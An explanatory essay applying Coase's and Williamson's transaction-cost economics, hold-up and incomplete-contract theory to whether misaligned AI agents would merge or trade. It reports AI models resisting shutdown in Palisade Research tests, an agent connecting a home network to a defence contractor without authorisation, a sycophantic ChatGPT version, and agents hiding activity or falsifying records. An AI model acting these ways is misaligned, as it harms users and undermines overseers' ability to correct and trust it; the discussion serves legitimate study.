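# Merge or trade: transaction-cost economics applied to misaligned AI agents

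## Coase's question, and what merging and trading mean for AI agents

Transaction-cost economics explains why firms do some work internally, under a manager's orders, and buy other work from other firms. Its explanation rests on the cost of arranging a purchase and the cost of running an organisation, both of which earlier theory mostly left out. The British economist Ronald Coase originated the approach, and the American economist Oliver Williamson later built it into a research programme. Coase won the 1991 Nobel Prize in economics for "discovery and clarification of the significance of transaction costs and property rights".

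AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, face a similar choice. Two agents with different goals may each control something the other could use, and they can either trade or merge into one system. In a 2008 mailing-list post, *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai put the question in these terms and took merging to mean building a third AI that pursues an average of both goals. Economists began writing on related questions only around 2025, and the literature is still small.

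### Why firms exist

Economists in the 1930s described an economy in which prices direct resources. If a resource earns more in one use than in another, it moves to the better-paid use until the difference disappears, without anyone giving an order. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) observed that this description does not hold inside a factory, where a worker moves between departments on instructions, regardless of relative prices. He quoted the economist D. H. Robertson, who described firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation". Coase asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate production by themselves.

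Coase rejected two existing explanations of why firms exist because neither showed why orders should replace prices. Maurice Dobb held that specialised work needs an integrating force, and Coase replied that prices already supply one. Frank Knight traced firms to uncertainty, arguing that people confident in their own judgement guarantee wages to others in return for directing them. Coase objected that a person with good judgement can sell it as advice, and that a building contractor works for a guaranteed sum without taking daily orders from the customer.

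Coase's answer was that using prices costs something. The buyer has to find out what the relevant prices are, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. A long contract saves on repeated negotiation, but the buyer cannot foresee exactly what will be useful in two years. So the contract states only the limits of what the supplier may have to do, and the buyer fills in the details later. In the standard case, employment, a single contract replaces many because the worker agrees to obey directions within certain limits in return for a wage.

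That raises the opposite puzzle, why one enormous firm does not do everything. Coase gave several reasons. The cost of organising one more transaction may rise as the firm grows, managers may put resources to worse use, and people may want higher pay to work in a large firm than in a small one. He expected organising costs and mistakes to grow as the work became more scattered and varied. Coase's boundary rule is therefore that a firm expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise.

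### Three costs and a worked example

A *transaction cost* is the cost of arranging an exchange between separate parties, including finding a partner, bargaining, contracting, checking and enforcing. Coase's term in 1937 was "marketing costs". The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Ronald Coase* (2023) also gives a wider definition, the cost of establishing and maintaining property rights, which would include the cost of fencing a field even if nobody wants to buy it. The narrow definition is more useful for comparing trade with merger. A *governance cost* is the cost of organising the same activity inside one unit under one command, including giving instructions, supervising and correcting misallocations.

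Production cost is separate from both. It is the labour, materials or electricity that the work itself uses, whoever does it. Williamson's *Transaction Cost Economics* makes this distinction by contrasting two views of the firm. Standard theory treats the firm as a production function, a technical rule that turns inputs into outputs, while transaction-cost economics treats it as a governance structure, a way of organising people and contracts.

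Suppose a firm needs ten tasks done, and production cost is the same wherever the work happens, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Buying any one task costs 12 in search, bargaining and checking. Organising tasks inside the firm costs 2 for the first, 4 for the second and 2*n* for the *n*th. The firm keeps a task inside as long as 2*n* is no more than 12, so it keeps six. (The sixth costs 12 either way, and by convention it stays inside.) A seventh would cost 14 to organise, so the firm buys that one and the remaining three. The six inside tasks cost 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 42 and the four bought ones cost 48, for a total of 90. Buying all ten would have cost 120, and organising all ten inside would have cost 110.

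The same comparison applies when production costs differ, but the boundary moves. If an outside supplier could do each task for 4 less in labour and materials, the net extra cost of buying would be only 8, and the firm would keep four tasks in-house. An invention such as the telephone, which lowers both transaction and governance costs, can move the boundary either way.

The same numbers can be used to work out when two firms should combine. Suppose trading with each other costs the firms 12, and each firm's *n*th task costs 2*n* to organise. If each firm runs two tasks, each pays 2 + 4 = 6. In a takeover, the absorbed tasks become the buyer's third and fourth and cost 6 + 8 = 14, which is 8 more than their old owner paid. The takeover is worthwhile because it saves an exchange that costs 12. If each firm runs three tasks, the absorbed tasks cost 8 + 10 + 12 = 30 instead of 12. The extra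 18 exceeds the 12 saved, so the firms do better to stay separate and trade. Coase's condition is that one producer takes over another only if the increase in organising cost is no greater than the cost of the market exchange the takeover removes.

### What "becoming one system" can mean

A *misaligned AI agent* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It need not be hostile. Developers shape an agent's goals indirectly, through training rewards and written instructions, and neither covers every case. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare this to a contract that cannot specify everything, and conclude that although such agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In a mild example from Arbel, Goldstein and Salib's *How to Count AIs* (2026), a version of ChatGPT trained on rewards for pleasing responses became so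 agreeable that it encouraged users in dangerous ideas. Two misaligned agents can have different unintended goals, so they may not agree with each other.

In *arm's-length exchange*, such agents trade while keeping separate goals, resources and control. The alternative is what economists call *integration*, bringing activities under one command. Coase called the general case "combination" and reserved "integration" for cases where the parties had previously traded with each other. Integration is harder to define for AI agents, because "one system" could describe three different arrangements.

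Under common command, as in human firms, one agent gives orders and others carry them out, while all of them keep their own goals. Arbel and colleagues describe an AI version in a proposal for companies that humans own and AIs run, where a digital key controls what each AI may do. They imagine two copies of one model, one prompted to book its user a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it can restrict the Copenhagen copy to a temporary permission to compare the prices of cars to the airport. An agent with quite different goals might still accept such terms in return for a small share of the company's resources to use as it liked.

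*Growth by copying* means that one agent takes on more work by running more instances of itself. The agent doesn't have to bargain with a stranger, but its copies may still conflict with it if its goal is indexical, meaning tied to the agent itself. For example, an agent that wants users to get help can share control with its copies, but if it wants to be the one who helps them, its copies would compete with it for the same resources.

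In a *merger*, agents with different goals hand their resources to one system that pursues an agreed compromise. Company law has no real equivalent. A merger of companies changes who may give the staff orders but leaves the staff's own ambitions as they were, whereas a merger of agents changes the goals of the system that does the work. From here on, "integration" of AI agents means merger or growth by copying, and does not include common command.

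The costs differ in kind as well as size. Suppose one agent tries to discover as many chemical compounds as it can and needs a batch of simulations every week. A second agent is good at simulations, but its goal is to make detailed maps of stars. Machine time costs the same under every option, so the figures here exclude it. Buying simulations costs 12 a batch. Gaining command over the astronomy agent costs 30 once and then 9 a week. Of that 9, 4 goes on instructions and 5 is *agency cost*, the loss that arises when someone acting for another has different goals. Here, the chemistry agent has to watch for machine time diverted to star maps, and it will not catch all of it. Copying itself costs the chemistry agent 120 once, to learn simulation, and then 3 a week to coordinate the copies. Merging costs 200 once, to agree on the compromise and check that the successor pursues it, and then 1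 a week.

| How long the need lasts | Buying | Common command | Copying | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | **60** | 75 | 135 | 205 |
| 12 weeks | 144 | **138** | 156 | 212 |
| 30 weeks | 360 | 300 | **210** | 230 |
| 60 weeks | 720 | 570 | 300 | **260** |

The figures are invented, and others could rank the options differently, but the pattern behind them is fairly general. Agency cost recurs for as long as the goals differ. Copying avoids agency cost but adds production cost, because the copier must learn what the other agent already knew. Most of the cost of a merger comes at the start, from bargaining and inspection. The merger column also omits the fact that the chemistry agent's successor will keep spending part of the joint resources on star maps, which may matter more to the chemistry agent than everything in the table.

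### How many agents are there?

All this arithmetic assumes we can tell where one agent stops and another begins. Arbel and colleagues open with a story where this is hopeless. A user lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult a service built on another company's model, send out a group of small open-source models and coordinate with the user's home assistant. At some point, an AI connects the house to a defence contractor's network without authorisation. The original and its copies might be one agent or eighteen, and the other models might be partners or tools.

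Two instances of a language model can have identical weights and still hold different information and work towards different ends, like the copies with their flights to Istanbul and Copenhagen. The weights are the numbers that training fixes, and every instance uses the same ones. What an instance does with them depends on its context, the text of its own conversation so far. At each new token, roughly a word or part of a word, the model draws on stored results from the earlier tokens. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) counts 64,000 such links feeding a single prediction after only a hundred tokens in Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones.

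Hardware is no better guide, since one conversation may pass through servers in several states and one chip may serve several conversations at once. Philosophers have considered several other candidates. One is the model itself, though it behaves very differently from one context to the next. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers the conversation thread, which can survive even when a provider switches models halfway through. Beckmann and Butlin favour the virtual instance, which is one model running on one conversation. They also take seriously two views based on personas, the characters that a model adopts, because experiments have found that training a model narrowly on insecure code can push it into a broadly malicious persona that turns up in unrelated conversations. If goals belong to personas, a single misaligned agent might be present in thousands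 of conversations that share no context.

These philosophers are looking for minds, but choosing between merging and trading requires a less demanding test. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two agents. If each is content so long as either of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and the law does better to treat the pair as one agent. The number of agents therefore depends on their goals. Applied to AI, this suggests counting instances as one agent when each treats the success of any of them as its own, regardless of what weights or context they share. Passing results between such instances is internal administration, while passing the same results between instances with rival goals is a trade.

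It is hard to tell which case applies. Researchers cannot yet read goals reliably from a model's weights, and behaviour is an unreliable guide, since two instances may act alike while pursuing different things. A little evidence comes from a 2025 test in which Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told models that the computer about to shut down held the only copy of them. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told this. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. But the added sentence also made the threat more vivid, which might have had the same effect by itself. Even a correct count can go out of date, because new weights, new instructions or a longer conversation can change what an agent pursues.

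### Where the comparison with firms is loose

Coase wrote about firms that had owners, employed people, and operated in a country with courts. AI agents may lack all of these, and each absence affects the argument differently.

Company mergers are easier to settle because the shareholders on both sides value money and can agree on a price. An agent devoted to compounds and an agent devoted to star maps may have no such common measure. Hadfield and Koh note that agents are typically trained on narrow goals, and ask what kind of record-keeping or money could serve as one. Company owners can also change their minds. Coase remarked that it is always possible to return to the open market if a firm organises its work badly. If two agents merge by creating a successor to replace them, they may no longer exist to reverse the decision.

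Courts enforce both of the arrangements Coase compared, market contracts and employment. A buyer can sue over a broken contract, and an employer has a legal right to direct the work; Coase checked his definition of the firm against the law of master and servant. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents lack the identity and registration systems through which companies sue and are sued. They consider registering each agent to an accountable human, or granting agents legal personhood with assets that a court could seize. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that societies could give AI systems particular rights and duties so that contracts can bind them. Such schemes might work for agents that operate openly, but a misaligned agent hiding its activity from its developer could hardly take a defaulting partner to court. Its transaction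 costs would have to include the cost of enforcing agreements privately.

Coase's governance costs rise partly because managers tire and make mistakes, and partly because many workers prefer to be their own masters. AI agents need not dislike work, and Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could build reward functions that rule out shirking and make monitoring unnecessary. One cannot assume this of misaligned agents, because their designers have already failed to give them the intended goals. Coase's rising curve describes human managers, so it isn't evidence of how steeply governance costs rise for AI agents. The 2*n* schedule may be far too steep for an agent that manages faithful copies of itself, and too gentle for one that manages agents with other plans.

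## Asset specificity and hold-up

Under Coase's rule, a firm compares the cost of a market exchange with the cost of organising the same work inside. Coase said little about which exchanges would be expensive, so people could explain any arrangement after the fact by pointing to some transaction cost, as Williamson complained in his 2009 Nobel lecture. Williamson wanted predictions that data could contradict, so he looked for observable features of a transaction that make trade between separate parties go wrong. The most important was *asset specificity*, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner has to move it from the intended partner to the next best use.

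### Why contracts leave gaps

The account rests on two assumptions about people. *Bounded rationality*, an idea from the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, means that people try to act rationally, but their foresight and ability to calculate are limited. Any agreement they write for something complicated is therefore an *incomplete contract*, one that does not say what happens in every situation that could matter. *Opportunism* means pursuing one's own interest with guile, for instance by misreporting costs. Williamson thought that most people keep their word on most days, and that the trouble comes when an event nobody planned for puts a lot of money at stake.

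The hold-up problem depends on assuming both limited foresight and opportunism. Parties with perfect foresight could settle everything in advance, even if they were dishonest, as long as a court would enforce the contract. Parties without that foresight could leave gaps in the contract and promise to fill them fairly, if they were perfectly honest.

Both assumptions seem to carry over to AI agents, with some changes. An agent can draft a much longer contract than a purchasing manager would have time to read, but it cannot list every situation that might arise over years of work, especially if its partner's behaviour is hard to predict. An agent also doesn't need anything like human greed to bargain hard. If it wants only to discover chemical compounds, better terms mean more machine time and so more compounds. But training that gave an agent the wrong goals might still have made it scrupulous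 about promises, in which case it would be fairly safe to trade with.

Transactions differ in asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency, all of which affect how much these human (or machine) failings cost. Asset specificity can come from a machine's design, its location, skills learnt on the job, capacity built for one customer, a brand name, or the need for delivery at a particular moment. Uncertainty is the likelihood of disturbances that the contract does not cover, and it grows with the length of the contract and the number of parts that have to fit together. Frequency is how often the transaction recurs.

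Asset specificity does little harm if nothing unexpected happens, and surprises do little harm if both sides can easily find another partner. The effect of frequency is less clear. A special organisation may be worth setting up for a weekly transaction but not for a single one. However, partners who trade weekly also have future business to lose, which makes ordinary trade safer, so Steven Tadelis and Williamson leave frequency out of the formal model in their survey of the field.

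### How competition turns into dependence

Suppose ten agents bid to keep agent B's accounts. Each could do the work for 20 a month, so competition brings the price down to about 20. After a year, the winner has learnt B's records and odd conventions, and its cost has fallen to 12, while a newcomer would still need 20. At renewal, any price between 12 and 20 leaves both sides better off than parting would, but competition no longer determines where in that range the price falls. A contest among many bidders has become an exchange between two parties who depend on each other, a change Williamson calls the *fundamental transformation*. Learning on the job is enough to cause it, even if nobody makes a deliberate investment.

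Bidders who expect this may offer less than 20 in the first round, which gives B some of their later gains in advance. That can even out the profits over the whole relationship, but it doesn't prevent the waste at renewal. Tadelis and Williamson illustrate the waste with two parties dividing 10. An arbitrator would give them 5 each. If only one hires a lawyer, that party gets 7.5. As long as a lawyer costs less than 2.5, each party does better by hiring one whatever the other does, so both hire lawyers and end up with 5 each, minus the fees.

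Dependent parties have to settle more than price. The same survey describes Boeing's 787 airliner, for which the company outsourced more work than it ever had before. By late 2007 the suppliers were absorbed in their own difficulties, the parts of the programme were poorly coordinated, and the aircraft was seriously late. Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in 2009, which Tadelis and Williamson say relieved the problem. The 787 had other troubles too, so the case illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

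### Measuring what is at stake

In a 1978 article, Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian called the amount at risk the *appropriable quasi-rent*. An installed asset's *quasi-rent* is what it earns above its running costs and salvage value. The appropriable part is what a partner could take without causing the owner to go elsewhere, so it depends on what the next best user would pay.

In their example, a publisher leases a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner pays $1,500 a day to run it, and its salvage value is equivalent to $1,000 a day. Subtracting both from the lease price leaves a quasi-rent of $3,000. If a second publisher would pay $3,500, the first can push the price down to just above that, so the appropriable part of the quasi-rent is $2,000. The owner has also committed $4,000 a day in fixed costs. At $3,500, the owner has only $2,000 left after running costs to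 cover them, and would never have installed the press on those terms.

Pushing down the price in this way is a *hold-up*, which means reopening the terms after a partner has made an investment that is worth less elsewhere. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that as appropriable quasi-rents grow, the cost of protecting them by contract usually rises faster than the cost of putting both activities under one owner. Their prediction about integration depends on that assumption.

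The publisher might also have something to lose, such as an edition it cannot print elsewhere in time. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?*, therefore define the quasi-rent for both sides together, as the best total payoff they can reach minus the total they would get if bargaining failed. In their model, each side receives what it could have got alone, plus half of whatever quasi-rent is not lost in haggling.

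### A worked case with two agents

Agent A runs a forecasting system, and agent B manages a network of warehouses. A must spend 110 to adapt its system to B's stock records. The adapted system would be worth 160 to B and 40 to anyone else. The project would therefore produce a joint gain of 50.

Suppose they agree to settle the price later. Once A has spent the 110, it cannot get the money back by refusing to deal. If talks fail, A sells the system elsewhere for 40 and B gets nothing. If they succeed, the two have 160 to share. The quasi-rent is 160 − 40 = 120. Splitting it equally gives A 40 + 60 = 100 and B 60, so A loses 10. An agent that foresees this will refuse to adapt the system, and the joint gain of 50 disappears. B also misses out on the 60 it would have gained, because its strong bargaining position after the investment deters A from investing.

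B can hold up A without anyone lying or breaking a promise, just by bargaining in the ordinary way after A's costs are sunk.

More generally, let *V* be the system's value to B, *v* its value elsewhere and *c* the cost of adapting it. With an even split, A receives *v* + (*V* − *v*)/2, the average of *V* and *v*. A invests only if *c* is no greater than that average, although the project is worthwhile whenever *c* is less than *V*. In the example, adaptations costing between 100 and 160 would benefit the pair, but A will not make them. A would break even if the value elsewhere rose from 40 to 60, or if a better bargaining position brought it 70 of the 120 instead of 60. If disputes used up a quarter of the quasi-rent, A would receive only 85.

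A binding contract would solve the problem by fixing a price between 110 and 160 before A spends anything, and integration would solve it by removing the need to bargain later. Either is worthwhile if it costs less than 50, and the agents should choose the cheaper one. A merger that costs 200 to arrange, like the one between the chemistry and astronomy agents, would take more than four projects of this size to pay for itself, even with no running costs.

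One cheaper option is for B to pay 30 in advance, which would leave A with a profit of 20 and B with 30. B would need to check that A really did the work, but the contract would have to cover only that one act. In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, a buyer can likewise pay a supplier to acquire an asset even though they cannot agree in advance how the supplier will use it. If the two agents expected to do a lot of business, the value of future deals might restrain B without any formal contract. B could also have a second agent adapt its own system, so that the two would compete on price, but this would cost another 110 to save a gain of 50. Ellingsen and Miettinen find that lower haggling costs make duplicate suppliers less attractive, which leads to more dependent pairs and more integration.

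Ellingsen and Miettinen argue that putting one party in command does not always end bargaining. This example illustrates their argument with invented figures. A supplier can do its regular project, worth 100 to itself, or a tailored one, worth 160 to the buyer in good conditions and 60 in bad ones. An independent supplier prefers the regular project, so the buyer has to bargain with it in good conditions, when the tailored project is worth 60 more. A buyer in command prefers the tailored project, so the supplier has to bargain in bad conditions, when the regular project is worth 40 more. If bargaining wastes the same share of these gains each time, command is better only when good conditions occur more than 40 per cent of the time. A merger of AI agents could avoid bargaining in both cases because the successor would have one set of goals, as long as the agreed compromise specified how to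 compare the two projects.

### Market, hybrid and hierarchy

Firms can also choose a *hybrid*, an arrangement between market and ownership such as a franchise, a joint venture or a long-term supply agreement. The parties stay legally separate but accept rules for adjusting to surprises. Williamson regarded such arrangements as unstable in the 1970s but had come to think them very common by 1985, according to Ménard's *Hybrids* (2021). In 1991 he gave them a full place in the theory.

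Each form adapts differently. In a market, each party responds to price changes on its own, keeps what it earns and can go to court over a breach. In a hierarchy, a manager gives orders to both sides and settles their disputes, and neither side keeps its own profits. The weaker incentives are partly deliberate, because a department that kept its own profits would resist any change that reduced them. Partners in a hybrid have to agree on changes because, as Ménard points out, they can neither act alone nor give orders. Their contract helps by allowing small deviations, requiring each side to disclose information and naming an arbitrator. One of Williamson's examples of such a contract was a 32-year coal supply agreement between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company.

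Williamson's 1991 theory compares the market, the hybrid and the hierarchy using three cost curves that leave out production cost. At zero specificity the market costs least, because a hierarchy's bureaucracy and weak incentives bring no offsetting benefit. All three costs rise with specificity. The market's rises fastest, since independent parties have more and more to fight over, and the hierarchy's rises most slowly. The hybrid lies between them in both starting cost and slope. Williamson gave no numbers, so the formulas below are invented, with *k* standing for specificity.

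| *k* | Market: 2 + 5*k* | Hybrid: 4 + 3*k* | Hierarchy: 10 + *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **2** | 4 | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | **10** | 12 |
| 4 | 22 | 16 | **14** |

The market is cheapest below *k* = 1, the hybrid between *k* = 1 and *k* = 3, and hierarchy above *k* = 3. The range where the hybrid is cheapest can disappear. If the hybrid's starting cost were 7 instead of 4, it would cost 13 at *k* = 2, where the market and hierarchy each cost 12, and it would not be cheapest at any level of specificity. Frequent surprises also make hybrids less attractive, because both sides must consent to each adjustment.

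Tadelis and Williamson work out a simpler version with two forms, market and hierarchy. An independent supplier controls its own production, so its efforts to cut costs are more effective. But changing an inadequate contract costs more when the supplier is independent, and more still when it bears its own production costs. The parties face that expense only if the contract proves inadequate and the buyer cannot find anyone else to make the change. In the survey's numerical example, the market is better whenever the product of these two probabilities is below one half. Thus even an irreplaceable supplier can stay independent if the contract fails less than half the time. The threshold of one half comes from the chosen numbers, and Tadelis and Williamson acknowledge that a different model might not multiply the two risks.

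For AI agents, the hierarchy curve corresponds to common command. Merger and copying would need separate curves, which would start much higher because of their upfront costs but might rise more slowly, since copies that share a goal, or a successor with a single goal, would have less to dispute. Merger and copying would then have the lowest costs at very high specificity, but we cannot determine from data on firms where that range begins.

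### Which AI assets are specific?

A general-purpose model is not a very specific asset, because an agent that loses one customer can use the same model for the next. Rented computing power is not very specific either, since an agent can stop renting it or use it for another job. Either could still become specific for a short time, for example if a partner withdrew computing power an hour before a deadline and no one else had any to spare.

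Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples, can be a general investment or one specific to a single customer. Many customers can use a model that A fine-tunes on general warehouse logistics, but only B can use one fine-tuned on B's private product codes. Developers often store fine-tuning as a small file of extra weights that works with only one underlying model, so the investment may also tie A to whoever controls that model.

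Shared memory is the record that two agents build up of past jobs, conventions and mistakes. Like the skills an employee learns in one post, it is worth most within the relationship that produced it, but unlike an employee's experience, it can be copied. If agents A and B both hold the complete record, B can give it to A's replacement, and A loses much of its hold over B. If only A holds it, B depends on A much as a firm depends on one long-serving engineer.

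Custom interfaces have been a good example of specific investment, since a connector between two particular systems is useless for any other pair. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) argues that AI is changing this. If 20 components each need a separate connection to every other, there are 190 connections to maintain. With a shared protocol, each component connects once, for a total of 20. Agents can also write the remaining connectors themselves and repair them when a system changes. The argument is a forecast from a cost model, and Klein and Wieczorek founded a company that builds infrastructure for such agents. The paper makes an exception for a firm's main systems of record, such as its accounts and customer files, where years of accumulated data still make switching expensive and favour integration.

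Sited hardware is the least movable of these assets. An owner can truck chips out of a data centre built beside a particular power plant, but the building and its grid connection have to stay. If the plant's operator raises the price of electricity, the owner has little choice but to pay.

Agents can also become dependent on an intermediary. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) describes one such intermediary, an orchestrator, which is an agent that takes a user's request, chooses among other suppliers' tools and assembles the work. A supplier may tune its product to the way one orchestrator ranks and tests tools. The orchestrator can then capture the quasi-rent from that investment, even if its technical interface is open to everyone. Hydari and Muzaffar think suppliers are safer if they also control the evidence, review and sign-off needed to defend an output, for example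 in an audit, because an orchestrator could not then replace them just by producing a similar answer.

A company that uses AI to write its own software avoids depending on a software vendor because it owns the code, but it comes to depend on the supplier of the AI that writes and maintains that code. In *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, Klotz (2026) therefore classes such software as a hybrid rather than pure in-house production.

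### Does cheap retraining remove the problem?

If A could retrain its system for another customer at little cost, the system would lose less value when B ended the deal. In the worked case, the system's value elsewhere only has to rise from 40 to 60 before A is willing to invest, and cheap retraining could plausibly raise it that much.

It also gives B more choice. Suppose any capable agent, including A, could now adapt a system to B's records for 55, and rivals would do so if paid in advance. Once A has adapted its own system, B will pay at most 55 for it, because that is what a replacement would cost. A will accept no less than 40. The range they bargain over shrinks from 120 to 15, and an even split gives A 47.5. That is still less than the 55 A spent, so A still needs some protection, but an advance of 8 would now be enough. The hold-up problem remains but is much smaller, so the most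 a merger could save by solving it is smaller too.

This works only if training was the hard part. If A holds the only copy of the shared memory, a rival that could train without limit would still lack the examples to train on. Agents may also respond to easier retraining by specialising more. Williamson notes that specificity is partly a design choice, since a buyer can accept worse performance in exchange for a more standard product. When tailoring becomes easy, agents may no longer see a reason to accept worse performance, and might tailor everything to one another. Each adaptation would then be easy to replace, but a long-standing pair could have thousands of them.

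### Evidence from firms

Researchers have tested the theory mostly by checking whether firms integrate more when assets are more specific. Tadelis and Williamson cite a count of more than 900 empirical papers published between 1980 and 2004, and the literature broadly supports the prediction. Klotz cites a review of 191 articles on information systems outsourcing, in which asset specificity was among the most consistent predictors of whether firms kept work in-house.

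One of the first such studies, by Kirk Monteverde and David Teece in 1982, covered 133 car components used by General Motors and Ford. They counted a component as made in-house if the company produced at least 80 per cent of its supply. An engineer rated how much design effort each component took, which Monteverde and Teece used because they reasoned that such effort creates know-how that is hard to move to another supplier. Components with higher ratings were more likely to be made in-house. But the rating is an indirect measure, because a part that takes a lot of engineering is usually complicated, and a company might make it in-house because it is hard to describe in a contract.

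Paul Joskow's studies of American coal in the 1980s used a more direct measure, location. Some power stations stand at the mouth of a mine, and each would lose much of its value without the other. Joskow found that these pairs relied on common ownership or very long contracts. In a 1987 study of nearly 300 coal contracts, those for mine-mouth stations ran more than a decade longer than otherwise similar ones. The coal evidence therefore supports a link between specificity and commitment better than a link between specificity and ownership, since many utilities facing severe dependence managed with a contract that courts could enforce.

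The best-known case of hold-up is more doubtful. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued in 1978 that exclusivity protected Fisher, but that the price formula then let Fisher exploit General Motors. Demand for closed cars rose sharply, and on their account Fisher kept its costs high and refused to build plants next to General Motors' assembly lines. General Motors completed its purchase of Fisher in 1926.

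Coase went back to the records and rejected the hold-up account. In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), he pointed out that General Motors had owned 60 per cent of Fisher since 1919 and that the Fisher brothers held senior positions in the parent company. He found no sign that Fisher had exploited the contract or refused to put plants where they were needed. In his view, General Motors bought the remaining shares to bring the brothers more fully into its management. He had earlier mentioned A. O. Smith, an independent firm that used specialised equipment to make car frames for General Motors for decades without being taken over. Klein defended the hold-up account in later articles, partly by pointing to a dispute over a body plant in Flint, Michigan. The statistical studies do not depend on who was right about Fisher, but Coase's reply is a reason not to infer a hold-up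 merely because a merger took place.

Even the larger studies usually show only that market trade does worse relative to integration as specificity rises. Tadelis and Williamson concede that these studies can seldom measure how fast the cost of each form changes. Without those rates, nobody can calculate how specific an asset must be before integration costs less than trade, which limits what the studies can predict about AI agents. Integration can also cause specificity, because a company that already makes a part itself has less reason to keep the design standard.

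Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Chad Syverson raised a different difficulty in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows* (2014). They used US Census data on shipments from individual plants to measure how much firms that own successive stages of production ship from one stage to the next. About half the upstream plants reported no shipments to downstream plants in the same firm, and at the typical plant internal shipments were well under 1 per cent of the total. If firms owned these plants mainly to secure supplies, one would expect them to ship much more internally. A firm might still own a plant as insurance against a supplier's threats, and the study did not measure how specific each input was. But hold-up over physical inputs looks like a poor explanation for much of the integration in the data.

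Atalay and colleagues suggested that common ownership helps firms share intangible inputs such as management skill. In support, they found that plants became more like the acquiring firm's other plants after they changed owners. AI agents could have a similar reason to integrate even if they had little to trade, since an agent's know-how may be its most valuable asset. But unlike a management team, an agent can sell a copy of its weights and stay independent.

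## Incomplete contracts, control rights and promises without courts

A binding price would have protected agent A, which had to spend 110 on a system worth 160 to B and only 40 to anyone else. If agents could write contracts that covered every such risk, they would have much less reason to merge. Real contracts leave gaps, so the choice between merging and trading depends partly on what causes the gaps and on who decides the matters a contract doesn't cover.

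### Why contracts have gaps

Some gaps in a contract exist because nobody foresaw the event. Others exist because describing every foreseeable event and agreeing on a response to each would take more effort than it is worth. Sometimes both parties can see what happened but cannot prove it to an outsider. Economists call such a fact *observable* but not *verifiable*. If B notices that A has become careless with its forecasts but cannot prove this to a judge, a clause requiring careful forecasts gives B little protection.

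Better AI would probably help most with drafting. An agent could write separate terms for thousands of product lines and check them for contradictions at very little cost. It is less clear how much AI would improve foresight. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) expect contracts to stay incomplete even between machines, because the machines add to the situations a contract would have to cover.

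AI agents could make performance easier or harder to verify. Logs and sensors can prove when A delivered a forecast and how accurate it was, but a log of A's working does not show whether a bad forecast came from carelessness or bad luck. Hadfield and Koh warn that without robust record-keeping, AI agents might erase or falsify their own records.

### Maskin and Tirole's objection

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that unforeseen events need not matter, even though they look like the hardest cause of gaps in contracts to remove. Nobody can write a clause about something they have not thought of, but parties who can attach probabilities to their possible gains and losses can write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

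Suppose B will need some adaptation of A's system next year. Neither agent can describe it yet, but both know that it will be worth either 90 or 160 to B. The contract says that B will name the value when the need arises and pay half of it. B would like to say 90 when the truth is 160, and save 35. So the contract lets A challenge the claim. If A does, B pays a fine of 100, which it will not get back, and may then buy the adaptation for 120. If the true value is 160, B will accept, which exposes the lie, and A receives the fine. If the true value is 90, B will refuse, and A must pay 100 as well. A therefore challenges only false claims, and B does better to tell the truth. (The figures are invented, and real proposals are more elaborate.)

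This result, known as the irrelevance theorem, requires among other things that when two events lead to the same payoffs, their relative likelihood does not depend on what the parties secretly did beforehand. Maskin and Tirole said that most existing models of incomplete contracts met the theorem's conditions, but they also gave examples that did not. In *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, Maskin (2002) added that the theorem shows only that being unable to describe events leaves the parties no worse off. Their contract may still be imperfect, because gaps can have other causes.

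The objection exposed a tension in the standard models, which assume that people are rational enough to calculate how an investment today will affect a negotiation years later, yet cannot write a contract about it. Tirole's *Incomplete Contracts* (1999) discussed this tension and argued that economists might be able to explain ownership and authority without assuming incomplete contracts. According to the economics site VoxEU, the argument so affected Oliver Hart, the best-known theorist of incomplete contracts, that in nearly all his later work he set aside the theory that had made him famous.

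The objection is strong for AI agents in that those that forecast payoffs well are closer to Maskin and Tirole's ideal parties than people are, and could operate complicated schemes of challenges and fines without getting confused. It is weak in that someone has to collect the fines. The scheme in the example also requires A to know B's true value, which is doubtful if B has unusual goals. Two agents without access to a court would have a contract full of gaps however well they could describe the future, because nobody would enforce the parts they had written down.

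### Ownership as the right to fill the gaps

In the theory that Hart later set aside, which he and Sanford Grossman set out in 1986, the owner of an asset such as a machine holds *residual control rights*, the right to decide how the asset is used when the contract does not specify this. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart says that these rights, like any other good, have a best allocation. Sometimes one owner should hold them all and sometimes several owners should share them, and this determines whether two firms should merge.

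Control matters because it affects bargaining, and bargaining affects who invests. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) gives the example of a mine that can treat its coal to suit a particular factory. The mine's incentive to do so depends on whether the factory owns the mine.

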